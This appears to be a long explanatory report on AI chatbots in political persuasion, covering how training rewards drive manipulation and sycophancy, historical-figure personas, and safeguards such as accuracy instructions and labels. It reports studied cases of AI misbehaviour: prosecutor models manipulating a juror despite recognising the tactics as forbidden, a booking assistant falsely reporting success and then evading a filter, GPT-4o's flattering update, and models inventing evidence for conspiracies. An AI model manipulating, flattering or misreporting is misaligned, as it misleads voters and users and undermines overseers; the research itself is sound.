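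Later research tested whether training on good examples can protect a model against a reward that encourages manipulation. Wei and colleagues trained some of their prosecutor models to imitate 614 transcripts that contained no manipulative strategies before training them to persuade a juror. Together with a prompt that defined acceptable and unacceptable strategies, this cut the number of manipulative strategies per case by 16% to 45%, depending on the model and on who had written the transcripts. Reinforcement learning for persuasion then reversed much of the improvement, despite the prompt. The model correctly identified the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning but still used them in its speeches.

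This is the most direct support for the proposal, because training the same model by imitation made it cleaner and rewarding it for persuasion made it worse again.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes a similar problem in a product that 500 million people used every week. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear, and it also fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

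OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem partly to a new reward in the update, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

That explanation supports only part of the case for less reinforcement learning, because one reward encouraged the flattery while another had been restraining it. A developer who removed both might still have ended up with a flattering model.

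The episode is also a poor test of the effect of rewards alone, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt and found changes that could have caused the flattery. OpenAI reduced the problem by editing the system prompt before it restored the old model.

Before the release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. If users enjoy being flattered, a trial that measures what they like will score flattery as an improvement. The same would be true if a campaign judged its chatbot by how many voters it won over.

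OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune that the model's behaviour clearly broke them. A written description of good character, for an assistant or a historical persona, may therefore have little effect if training rewards something else.

### The same pressure without reinforcement learning

An operator can make a model more persuasive without reinforcement learning. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, prompting models to use facts in their arguments made them more persuasive and less accurate. Using a reward model to choose the Llama models' replies had the same two effects.

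Choosing among replies can also make a rare falsehood common. If 10% of a chatbot's drafts contain the invented statistic, the chance that at least one of 12 drafts contains it is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

If the reward model always scores drafts with the statistic higher, 72% of tenants will receive it, even without any change to the chatbot's training. Reinforcement learning can shift the chatbot's behavior further, because each round starts from the model that the previous round changed.

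Supervised fine-tuning has a similar weakness when a model learns from examples chosen by audience approval. El and Zou trained models to imitate the messages that a simulated audience preferred, including campaign statements and social media posts about news events. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.0% in the Qwen model but fell from 7.8% to 6.6% in the Llama model. Avoiding reinforcement learning therefore did not prevent an increase in disinformation, though the increase was not inevitable.

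Williams and colleagues also found similar results in preliminary experiments when they replaced their main training method with a variant of expert iteration, in which a model imitates its own highest-rated attempts. They attribute the results to the imperfect feedback rather than the training method. If they are right, a rule against reinforcement learning would leave a large loophole. A campaign could collect the conversations that won over the most voters, train a model to imitate them, repeat the process and truthfully say that it had used only supervised fine-tuning.

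### When imitation makes a model less accurate

Training a model to imitate examples can do harm even when nobody selects the examples for their popularity. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations and had a model rewrite each reply in a warmer tone while keeping its content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies.

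The warm models' error rate on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and to about 12 points when they expressed sadness. Most of the warm models scored about as well as before on two tests of general ability, so the training does not seem to have damaged their overall ability.

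Suppose a tenant writes that she has just lost her home and that rents in her city have doubled in a year, when they have risen by 10%. A chatbot with a warm persona may be less likely to correct her, especially because she is upset. If it doesn't correct her, it would reinforce a false belief relevant to her vote, even though it was never rewarded for changing people's minds.

To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the problem, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more so. Asking a model to be warm in its system prompt caused the same problem, but less strongly and less consistently. The character a model imitates therefore seems to matter more than whether it learns that character from examples or from a prompt. The journal version has a more cautious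 title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, which implies that a model might be warm without these problems.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, looked for a way to avoid such side effects. They studied a different one, in which warmth training makes a model easier to trick into giving harmful answers, and asked whether the training examples were responsible. In their training data, difficult and disagreeable users receive warm, calming replies. Ordinary warm replies may teach a model that kindness means going along with the user, while examples like these can teach it to be kind without doing so.

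Training a model on a narrow task can also make it broadly harmful, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found it in models they trained to write insecure code, and Marks and colleagues describe it in a model trained to give incorrect answers to medical questions. By analogy, a developer who fine-tuned a persona on a politician's misleading speeches might get a model that also misleads people about other subjects.

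Research on models' internal activity gives another reason to doubt that the training method is decisive. Marks and colleagues cite work that found patterns of activity corresponding to traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Training data, system prompts and examples within a conversation can all strengthen or weaken these patterns, so a developer who uses less reinforcement learning can still end up with a sycophantic model.

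### What a model could lose

Developers use reinforcement learning for much more than making models popular. OpenAI says it rewards answers for being correct, helpful and safe, and for following its published rules. With less of this training, a model might flatter users less but also make more mistakes or refuse fewer dangerous requests.

A model that has had little post-training of any kind also has tendencies learned from human writing, and its safety depends on what that writing contains. Marks and colleagues report that assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips, a goal they presumably picked up from human writing about dangerous AI. In an experiment they cite, adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

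Rewards can also teach even-handedness. Suppose a developer asks a model for the best case for a rent cap and the best case against it, and graders score each answer from 0 to 100. The developer could define the reward as

reward = average score − gap between the two scores

A model that scores 80 for one side and 50 for the other receives the average minus the gap, which is 65 − 30 = 35. If it scores 60 for both, it receives 60, so training would favour equally good arguments for both sides over one excellent argument. The developer can apply this reward to thousands of topics without writing a model answer for each. However, the reward penalises unequal answers even when one side has better evidence.

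Post-training can make a model more or less truthful, depending on how it is done. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, training by imitation made the Llama models more accurate, while the newer version of GPT-4o was less accurate than the older one. Comparing the two GPT-4o versions can't show whether reinforcement learning or another part of training caused the drop.

### How much, for what and from whom

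"Less reinforcement learning" combines three separate choices a developer makes: the amount of training, what the score measures and who gives the score. The examples so far differ in all three.

| Training | Amount | What the score measured | Who gave it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot rated by users | Several rounds | Users' satisfaction | Simulated users | Manipulation |
| Prosecutor, original reward | 100 steps | Change in the juror's belief | Simulated juror | More manipulation |
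| Prosecutor, with penalties | 200 steps | Change in belief, minus manipulative strategies | Simulated juror and AI judge | Less manipulation |
| GPT-4o update | Undisclosed | Several qualities, including users' approval | Several sources, including real users | More flattery |

The clearest comparison is between the two prosecutors. Wei and colleagues repeated their training with a reward that subtracted 0.3 for each type of manipulative strategy the prosecutor used, the same amount it earned for raising the juror's probability of conviction by 30 percentage points. After twice as many steps as in the original training, the number of manipulative strategies per case had fallen by more than half. More reinforcement learning had produced a less manipulative model because the researchers had changed the reward.

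The same thing happens in the tenant example. If a fact-checker takes 2 points off any reply with an invented statistic, such a reply scores 0 instead of 2. Weak training then reduces the share of these replies from 10% to 4%, and strong training reduces it to 0.2%, whereas stronger training made the problem worse under the first reward.

In the simulated trials, the smaller prosecutor's effect on the juror grew by 27% during training with penalties for dishonesty, compared with about 76% under the original reward. The best results came from combining the penalties with clean transcripts written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. In the larger of the two main prosecutor models, this combination cut manipulative strategies by 61% while increasing the effect on the juror by 49%. A campaign that cares only about winning would still have a reason to leave out the penalties.

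The penalties mostly reduced coercive strategies, such as insisting that the juror change its mind. Fabrication and misrepresentation were harder to remove, which is a serious limitation for political chatbots because their main known fault is inaccuracy. The same AI model played the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the strategies afterwards, so the prosecutor may also have learned to manipulate in ways that this model did not detect.

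Williams and colleagues saw this kind of evasion when they had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

Another approach is to teach a model to recognise its own fabrications, since training for persuasion had damaged that ability. Wei and colleagues added this task to the prosecutors' training, and the prosecutors became almost perfect at it. But they used about as many manipulative strategies as before, because the training still rewarded those strategies.

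It matters who scores a model's replies, because the model can adapt to that person. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate a reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But users reveal a lot about themselves during a conversation, so the model can tailor its tricks to each one.

Voters are especially poor judges of a persuader's honesty because they rarely notice false claims. A voter who believes an invented figure and changes her mind gives the chatbot a high score because the deception worked. A fact-checker can score the figure's accuracy without being the target of the persuasion. However, whoever employs the fact-checkers then gains influence over what the model treats as true, which is a problem when the facts are politically disputed.

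### The missing experiment

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. In the study, 835 Americans read short texts on ten issues, such as whether Washington, DC should become a state. Some read neutral texts or texts by GPT-4. The others read texts from one of three versions of a small Llama model, each with one more stage of training than the last.

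The first version had learned from conspiracy websites. Training it to imitate persuasive arguments then increased the average change in opinion by 73%, or 0.3 standard deviations. A final stage of preference optimisation, in which the model learned from pairs of more and less persuasive arguments, had no detectable further effect.

This is only weak evidence that imitation makes a model persuasive and that rewards add little. Preference optimisation used a fixed set of arguments, whereas in reinforcement learning the model would have tried out its own replies and received scores for them. The arguments also came from the same collection as those in the previous stage, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. The benefit of imitation may be inflated too, because the comparison was with a model trained on conspiracy theories. GPT-4 did no better than the neutral texts, which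 is surprising because it has often changed opinions in other experiments. Most importantly for the safety question, Dalmiere and colleagues did not measure accuracy.

A better test would start from one base model and train several versions of it for the same political task.

| Version | Training | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, only example conversations in the prompt | The starting point |
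| 2 | Imitation of political arguments written by people | Imitation alone |
| 3 | As version 2, with a reward model choosing among 12 replies | Selection without reinforcement learning |
| 4 | Imitation of the model's own most persuasive replies | Supervised fine-tuning on what works |
| 5 | Reinforcement learning for changing opinions | Reward for persuasion |
| 6 | As version 5, with penalties for false claims and flattery | A different reward |
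| 7 | Reinforcement learning for accuracy and even-handedness only | Reward without a persuasion target |

Versions 4 to 7 would start from version 2, so that all had seen the same human writing. The researchers could train these versions on simulated voters and save copies at several points during training, to separate the effect of how much a version is trained from the effect of what it is trained to do. They could also train a second copy of version 5 with scores from a reward model built on real people's reactions, to see whether the source of the scores matters.

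Researchers would then randomly assign real participants to talk to one of the versions or to a control chatbot about the same issues. They would measure the persuasive effect, count accurate and inaccurate claims, and have people judge replies for flattery without knowing which version wrote them.

Such an experiment is within reach. Suppose the final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for people's first answers, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two versions at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people they need in each group is

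2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 2² ≈ 1,570

Eight groups would require about 12,500 people, less than a third of the number who took part in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Comparing every pair of versions reliably would require more people. Some versions would probably mislead participants, so the researchers would have to correct any false claims afterwards.

Comparing accuracy alone could still give the wrong answer, because a model may make fewer false claims only because it is less persuasive. Suppose the imitation model moves opinion by 6 points with one false claim per conversation, and the model rewarded for persuasion moves it by 10 points with four. The researchers should also prompt the imitation model to supply more facts until it reaches 10 points. If it then makes four false claims as well, the cause is the demand for persuasion, and cutting reinforcement learning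 would not help. If it still makes only one, the proposal would have the evidence it currently lacks.

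## Whether historical characters make safer political speakers

The remaining part of the proposal is to base the persona on a historical figure. This is appealing because outsiders can check the persona against the record that person left. A company that invents a plain-speaking conservative can change the character's opinion of rent caps whenever it likes, and no outsider could show that the new opinion is wrong. Henry George's books, however, have not changed since he died in 1897. If a George chatbot opposed taxing land, any reader of *Progress and Poverty* could show that it had misrepresented him.

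A historical figure's record also gives a developer far more to work from than a page of description. It shows how the person treated opponents and acted when their principles became inconvenient. And a known figure has a visible point of view, which a seemingly neutral assistant lacks.

All of this assumes that the chatbot's George resembles the George of the books.

### The Hamilton of the musical

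A model may instead reproduce the popular image of a figure. Jacob Thomas, a data scientist who builds historical personas, argued this at an AI engineering conference in *The Miranda Hypothesis* (Thomas, 2026). In his main example, a model playing Alexander Hamilton, the first US treasury secretary, answers a question about slavery by saying that he opposed it throughout his public life and belonged to the New York Manumission Society, an anti-slavery group.

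Hamilton was indeed a member, but he also handled transactions involving enslaved people for his in-laws and clients, and he depended on a coalition of slaveholders whom he did not publicly oppose. Historians dispute how to weigh the transactions and the coalition, and the model's answer included neither.

Thomas named his hypothesis after Lin-Manuel Miranda, who wrote the 2015 musical *Hamilton*. The reviews, lyrics, lesson plans and online posts inspired by the musical contain far more text than the Federalist Papers, the essays Hamilton wrote with two colleagues, which run to about 175,000 words. Training a model to predict all this text does not by itself give a letter from 1789 more weight than a tweet from 2019. According to Thomas, the model blends these sources into a composite that sounds right but doesn't match Hamilton at any particular moment of his life.

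Thomas expects training on human preferences to make this worse, because the people who rate the answers know the same musical and may prefer the Hamilton they recognise. That would be another reason to use less of this training, but Thomas has not tested this prediction.

His examples show that models make this kind of error, but not that the musical causes it. Ron Chernow's 2004 biography, on which Miranda based the show, already presented Hamilton as a committed opponent of slavery. To test for the musical's influence, researchers could question ChronoGPT, a series of models that *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes in its survey of earlier work. Its developers trained a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, using only text available by then. If the musical is responsible, versions from after 2015 should play Hamilton as a more wholehearted abolitionist than earlier versions do, though the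 models are small and may not play him well enough to tell.

Standard tests of personas would probably miss the problem. InCharacter, for example, uses interviews to compare a persona's personality with the way people perceive the character. Thomas quoted a score of 80.7% in connection with Hamilton, but according to the write-up of the talk, the test covered 32 characters and the score is not specific to Hamilton. If people get their idea of Hamilton from the musical, a test like this would reward a model for repeating the musical's version.

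### Which Lincoln

Even an accurate persona needs a date, because a historical figure's views can change over time. Thomas asked a model playing Abraham Lincoln when a president may go to war without Congress. Its answer was that the president has inherent authority to act in an emergency, and that history had vindicated those who acted to preserve the Union. Thomas compares this answer with Lincoln's position in 1847, when he was a congressman and attacked President Polk's war with Mexico as unconstitutional. In a letter of February 1848, Lincoln argued that the Constitution gave Congress the power to make war so that no one man could force a war on the country.

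With the historian Rick Halpern, Thomas has planned an experiment to see whether a model can keep four Lincolns apart:

- the critic of Polk's war in 1847
- the opponent of slavery who in 1858 denied favouring Black citizenship
- the unionist who in 1860 promised not to touch slavery where it existed
- the wartime president of 1862–65.

The model will receive only the date, a modern biography, or Lincoln's own writings from that time. Five questions for each combination make 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 answers, which a historian will score without knowing what the model received:

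score = 0.40 × freedom from anachronism + 0.35 × agreement with the sources + 0.25 × plausibility at that moment

The historian left style out of the scoring because a convincing voice can hide reasoning that Lincoln could not have used. An answer with marks of 20, 30 and 40 out of 100 would score 28.5, however much it sounded like Lincoln. Thomas predicts that Lincoln's own writings will produce the fewest anachronisms, and that the biography will produce a more coherent Lincoln than the real one.

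Thomas had not run the experiment at scale when he gave the talk, so the evidence so far is a handful of answers he chose himself. According to the write-up, a strict 1847 collection would have to exclude the letter of 1848, which shows how hard it is to give a persona an exact date.

When a historical character is used for political persuasion, the choice of date matters as much as the model's accuracy. A campaign that wants a stronger presidency can use a chatbot based on Lincoln in 1862, its opponents can use one based on Lincoln in 1847, and both chatbots could quote genuine documents. The historical record therefore limits an operator less when the person changed his mind.

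### What the model treats as true

A model may drop a character as soon as a voter objects if the persona changes only what the model writes. If the persona also changes what the model treats as true, the model may repeat the errors of the character's time. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested both possibilities with 15 personas, of which ten were historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and five were typical people of an era.

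Sturgeon and colleagues used truth probes, which rely on activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads a statement. Lu and colleagues used the same kind of numbers to measure how assistant-like a reply was. To build a probe, Sturgeon and colleagues recorded the activations for 800 true and 800 false statements and fitted a formula that separates the two groups. The formula scores how strongly the model seems to treat a new statement as true. The researchers set the scale so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

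A persona might raise the score of every false statement without the model adopting anyone's beliefs. To rule this out, the researchers compared two kinds of claims that are equally false today. People of the persona's era believed the first kind, such as the claim, in Darwin's case, that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. The second kind covered the same topics, but the person would have rejected them. A model that had adopted Darwin's beliefs should treat only the first kind as truer.

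The researchers also wrote a claim into the model's side of a conversation and then replied that many experts disagreed, to see whether the model would defend it. In another test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table shows the results for the larger of their two main models, Llama 3.3.

| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
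|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training from a written description | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training on bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After fine-tuning on answers in character, the model identified itself as the historical person 98% of the time, but its truth scores hardly changed. System prompts and example conversations also changed what the model wrote much more than what it treated as true. Even so, the fine-tuned model defended 14% of the claims that people of the era had believed, compared with only 0.5% of those they would have rejected. When it abandoned a claim, it often stayed in character.

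Character training changed the model more deeply. The trained model defended most of the era's errors and denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original Llama did. The last row, included for comparison, shows emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that can follow from narrow training. Its figures come from different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so they do not show exactly how much deeper this change was.

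These results create a dilemma for the proposal. A shallow persona is easy to correct, but the model seems to treat the persona's statements as false, and the persona may be too unstable to act as a safeguard. Deepening the persona makes it more stable, but it may then keep asserting claims that were disproved a century ago.

The researchers tested only factual claims, so the dilemma may be less severe for political values. A Lincoln persona might immediately give up his belief in the aether but still hold firmly to his view of the Union. The probes may also measure how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model believes it, and a claim's probe score only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it (a correlation of 0.21).

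Betley and colleagues reported in December 2025 that fine-tuning a model on individually harmless facts about a historical figure could bring out the figure's wider character, including views that the training examples never mentioned. George, for instance, argued for taxing land but also against Chinese immigration. A model trained only on his life and economics might also argue against Chinese immigration, even though an auditor would find nothing objectionable in the training examples.

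### Models that have read only old texts

Some researchers exclude later material by training models only on texts from before a cut-off year. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) argues that this is necessary because no prompt can make a modern model forget what happened later. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) adds that such prompts are especially unreliable when later knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. For example, a model told the year is 1912 might avoid mentioning the First World War but still advise against buying German bonds.

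Göttlich's team built Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. Larger models followed in 2026. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, on English texts from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English texts from before 1931.

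Keeping later information out of these models was difficult. Despite filtering, an earlier version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the released version can give some information about the United Nations. TypewriterLM picked up information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act because the library catalogue dated some long-running journals by the year they began. But when Luo and colleagues asked several of these models about events after their cut-offs, fewer than 1% of the answers contained information about the event.

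The models' ignorance of the past is a bigger problem. The same test used events that a modern model could describe and date correctly. Talkie correctly described and dated 34.5% of the events before its cut-off, and TypewriterLM 6.2%. A chatbot this unreliable about its own era would be a poor source on that era and an even worse one on a present-day election.

These models also show what a developer might lose by cutting back on training after pretraining. Talkie scored 2.9% on the test before post-training and 34.5% after it. Its makers fine-tuned it on question-and-answer pairs made from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, then used reinforcement learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring its replies. Levine and colleagues admit that the reinforcement learning gave talkie some modern habits. For example, an earlier version wrote in listicles after this training.

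Luo and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned TypewriterLM on answers built almost entirely from the words of pre-1913 documents, and its score rose from 0.9% to 6.2%. The two models differ in size and training text, so the comparison can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

A model trained on old texts can also repeat their prejudices. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. It said no and argued for racial segregation. It also described women as intellectually inferior to men. Polay and colleagues object that a casual user could take such answers for what everyone thought in 1930, even though the printed record probably overrepresents white, male and elite writers. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* found a similar skew in the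 characters talkie produces, who tend to be physicians, journalists and gentlemen.

Models pick up the attitudes of more recent periods too. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules"*, a 2025 paper on bias in fiction, fine-tuned models on novels from different decades. The models portrayed women in leadership roles 8% of the time after training on books from the 1950s and 22% after training on books from the 2010s.

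Talkie's makers warn that its output can be offensive, and they later added a filter that hides flagged answers behind a "Show it anyway" button. A developer could go further and train the prejudices out, but a Lincoln who had never spoken against Black citizenship would be as misleading as the Hamilton who had always fought slavery. The more of a historical figure's prejudices a developer removes, the less the figure's record supports what the character says.

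A training cut-off year also does not turn a model into a particular person. Thomas points out that a model trained on texts up to 1789 would avoid the influence of the musical *Hamilton* but would still average everything people had written about Hamilton by then. Old texts do help with style, which Thomas's scoring leaves out. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 reproduced the prose of the period much better than a modern model did, although its writing was less coherent.

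A model whose knowledge ends decades ago also can't discuss current policy without help. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. To get an opinion on this year's budget, an operator would have to supply the modern facts, and could slant the answer by choosing which ones to include.

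### Borrowed authority

Political groups already use AI versions of historical figures, mostly for their prestige. In 2025, the conservative media organisation PragerU made AI-generated videos of the American founders for an exhibition with the White House. In India, the party of M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister of Tamil Nadu who died in 2018, has used an AI-generated version of him to praise the leadership of his son, who succeeded him as party leader. Before Indonesia's 2024 election, a politician from the Golkar party shared a video in which Suharto, the country's long-time authoritarian ruler who died in 2008, appealed to voters.

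These were scripted videos, so they are weak evidence of how a chatbot would behave in conversation. But they rely on borrowed authority, as a historical chatbot would. People may give an argument more weight because of who seems to be making it. That can be reasonable when the speaker knows the subject and has thought about the question. But Lincoln never considered a present-day tax bill, and a Lincoln chatbot's words come from a model that someone else configured. If a voter accepts the argument because of his name, the chatbot has bypassed the voter's reasoning, which makes it manipulative.

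A historical character's borrowed authority also weakens the argument that a visible point of view makes a persona safer. Voters who know that Henry George wanted to tax land can allow for that bias. But Lincoln has admirers in both American parties, so few voters would be on their guard against him, and a campaign would have good reason to choose him over George.

Invented quotation is a related risk. In one of the PragerU videos, the John Adams character tells viewers that facts do not care about our feelings, a slogan associated with the present-day commentator Ben Shapiro. The real Adams said in 1770 that facts are stubborn things, which is similar enough that a viewer might not suspect a substitution. Historians can check every line in a video, but a chatbot writes new ones in every conversation. Screenshots of those lines can also reach people who never saw a label identifying them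 as AI-generated.

Dead people can't consent to being used as political speakers or object afterwards, whereas a living politician can disown a fake endorsement within the hour. Asking relatives for permission doesn't always solve this. Karunanidhi's son stood to gain from his father's praise, and Lincoln has no close family left to ask, since his last undisputed descendant died in 1985. Historical characters are also real people, unlike the invented identities in the Reddit experiment, and their reputations may suffer from what a model generates in their name.

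### One tax question, three speakers

Suppose a voter asks whether her state should put an extra 2% tax on incomes above $1 million to pay for schools. Suppose also that officials expect the tax to raise $2 billion a year and that the state has 3 million families.

A Lincoln chatbot could draw on his record to argue for or against taxes. In 1843 he helped write a party circular favoring tariffs over direct taxes and comparing tax collectors to locusts. As president he signed the first federal income taxes to pay for the Civil War. A careful chatbot would give both facts with their dates and add that neither settles how to fund schools in peacetime. A more persuasive one might tell a voter that Lincoln taxed the wealthy to save the Union, and ask whether she would do less for her children. The claim about Lincoln's taxes has a basis in the record, but the question about her children is a modern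 campaign's argument presented as his.

The demagogue could also be a historical character. Huey Long, a Louisiana senator whose opponents called him a demagogue, wanted in the 1930s to cap large fortunes and guarantee every family a share of the wealth. A chatbot in his style might promise each family $5,000 from the new tax. For 3 million families, that would cost $15 billion, more than seven times the $2 billion the tax would raise. Sharing out all the revenue would give each family about $667 and leave nothing for the schools. The chatbot's character would have a documented record and an obvious point of view, but the false promise would still be in character.

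A plain assistant would probably give the official estimate, summarise the arguments on each side and decline to choose between them. It has no famous name to lend weight to its answer. It can still slant the summary by leaving things out, and the voter has less reason to look for a slant than she would have with Long.

Of the three, the careful Lincoln might serve her best, because she could check his sources and would know that they didn't settle the question. But that version is safer because it is honest about the evidence, and a developer could build the same honesty into an ordinary assistant. History also includes dishonest characters, and an operator who wants votes may prefer one of them.

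It is still unclear how much a famous name adds to persuasion. The experiments by Hackenburg, Lin, Chen and their colleagues did not present voters with a named historical figure, and the partisan role-play experiment deliberately concealed who the model was imitating. Research that exposes present-day people to historical models is only beginning, and *Time Machine Experiments* describes its own small trial as among the first.

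In a simple test, researchers would show randomly chosen groups the same argument for the school tax, attributed to Lincoln, to Long or to an unnamed assistant. Any difference between the groups would come from the name. If the argument moved opinion by 9 points from the assistant and 12 from Lincoln, borrowed authority would account for 3 of the 12. Researchers would then need to let the chatbots talk freely and count their false claims, since a character also affects which arguments a model makes and how it responds when a voter objects.

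## Safeguards against harmful political persuasion

The same model can play a careful Lincoln or a dishonest one, so choosing a character is not enough to protect voters. Other safeguards target the claims a chatbot makes, what voters know about it, or the people who build and run it. Measures that target claims have been tested fairly thoroughly, but there is much less evidence about the policies and laws that restrict developers and campaigns.

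### Telling a model to be accurate

The easiest safeguard to implement is an instruction to tell the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested such an instruction on conspiracy theories, where it is easier to say which side is wrong than in most political disputes. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. An automated fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false.

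The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The table shows how far belief moved on a 0–100 scale.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

These are changes from before to after the conversation, without a control group. Earlier studies with the same design found almost no change among people who chatted about something else.

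OpenAI's standard safeguards made no detectable difference. The accuracy instruction cut the model's ability to spread conspiracy beliefs by about 60% but barely affected its ability to reduce them.

Part of that drop came from refusals. In about 15% of conversations the model did not argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. For the overall average to be 4.6, belief in the other 85% must have risen by

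(4.6 + 0.15 × 14.4) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 8 points

A model told to make only true claims mostly did so, and was still about two-thirds as persuasive as one without that instruction. It stressed suggestive facts and left out the context that explained them. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. A fact-checker who examines each claim separately will find little wrong.

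The instruction would probably weaken a persuader less in politics. Most positions on rent or pensions are not false in the way a conspiracy theory is, and in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims did not seem to make a model more persuasive. A campaign could therefore drop its false claims without becoming much less persuasive, and still present a one-sided list of true ones.

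The instruction also works only while the operator leaves it in the system prompt. The fourth experiment, which gave four frontier models permission to invent evidence, suggests that a developer can build similar restraint into a model. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points among people assigned to hear its case for it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 tried in 88% to 97% of conversations and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Between 41% and 89% of their claims were false. The comparison does not show which part of GPT-5.2's training caused the difference.

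### Corrections and shorter replies

A timely correction can reverse the effect of misleading persuasion. After each conversation in which a chatbot argued for a theory, a second chatbot told the participant that the first had misled them, then rebutted its false claims. Among people who had talked to the standard GPT-4o, this lowered belief by 15.4 points, to slightly below its level before the first conversation.

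These conditions were close to ideal, because the correction came within minutes and the second chatbot had access to exactly what the first had claimed. A campaign's opponents would need its chatbot's conversation records to do the same.

People were also more careful about what they would repeat in public. Talking to a model that argued against a theory cut the share willing to post in support of it by 24 percentage points. Talking to one that argued for it raised that share by about 9 points at most, an increase that could be due to chance. The posts were hypothetical, but the result suggests that some people who come to believe a false claim will keep it to themselves. That offers little protection in an election, because people vote in private.

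Limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies would directly reduce the number of claims it makes. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to the pace of human debaters in 2026, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Such a limit would make a general assistant much less useful, but a regulator could apply it only to campaign chatbots. No one has tested whether voters would then send more messages to get the same number of claims.

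### What labels can do

Many lawmakers want AI-generated content to carry a label because they expect labels to make people more sceptical of it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans. GPT-4o wrote messages in favour of four policies that few people have firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants read the same text, but the researchers attributed it to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to no one.

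Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this increase by only 0.1 points compared with no label, and the 95% confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the effect. About 95% of those who saw the label believed that an AI had written the message, so the result was not due to people missing or doubting the label.

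Other studies seem to contradict this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people can call an argument weak and still change their minds after reading it. Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions directly because earlier work had found that ratings of a political message did not reliably match its effect on opinion.

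Their result has limits. The label described the AI as an expert, which may have given it some authority, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages. Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. The experiment also used single messages, although Chen and colleagues similarly found in a 2025 experiment that disclosing that a chatbot was an AI did not make it less persuasive.

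Labels can still be useful for other reasons. If ten accounts in a gardening group all praise a rent cap, an AI label on each would warn readers not to count them as ten independent opinions. Labels also let people decide whether to start a conversation with an AI, and help platforms and researchers find AI content and trace its source.

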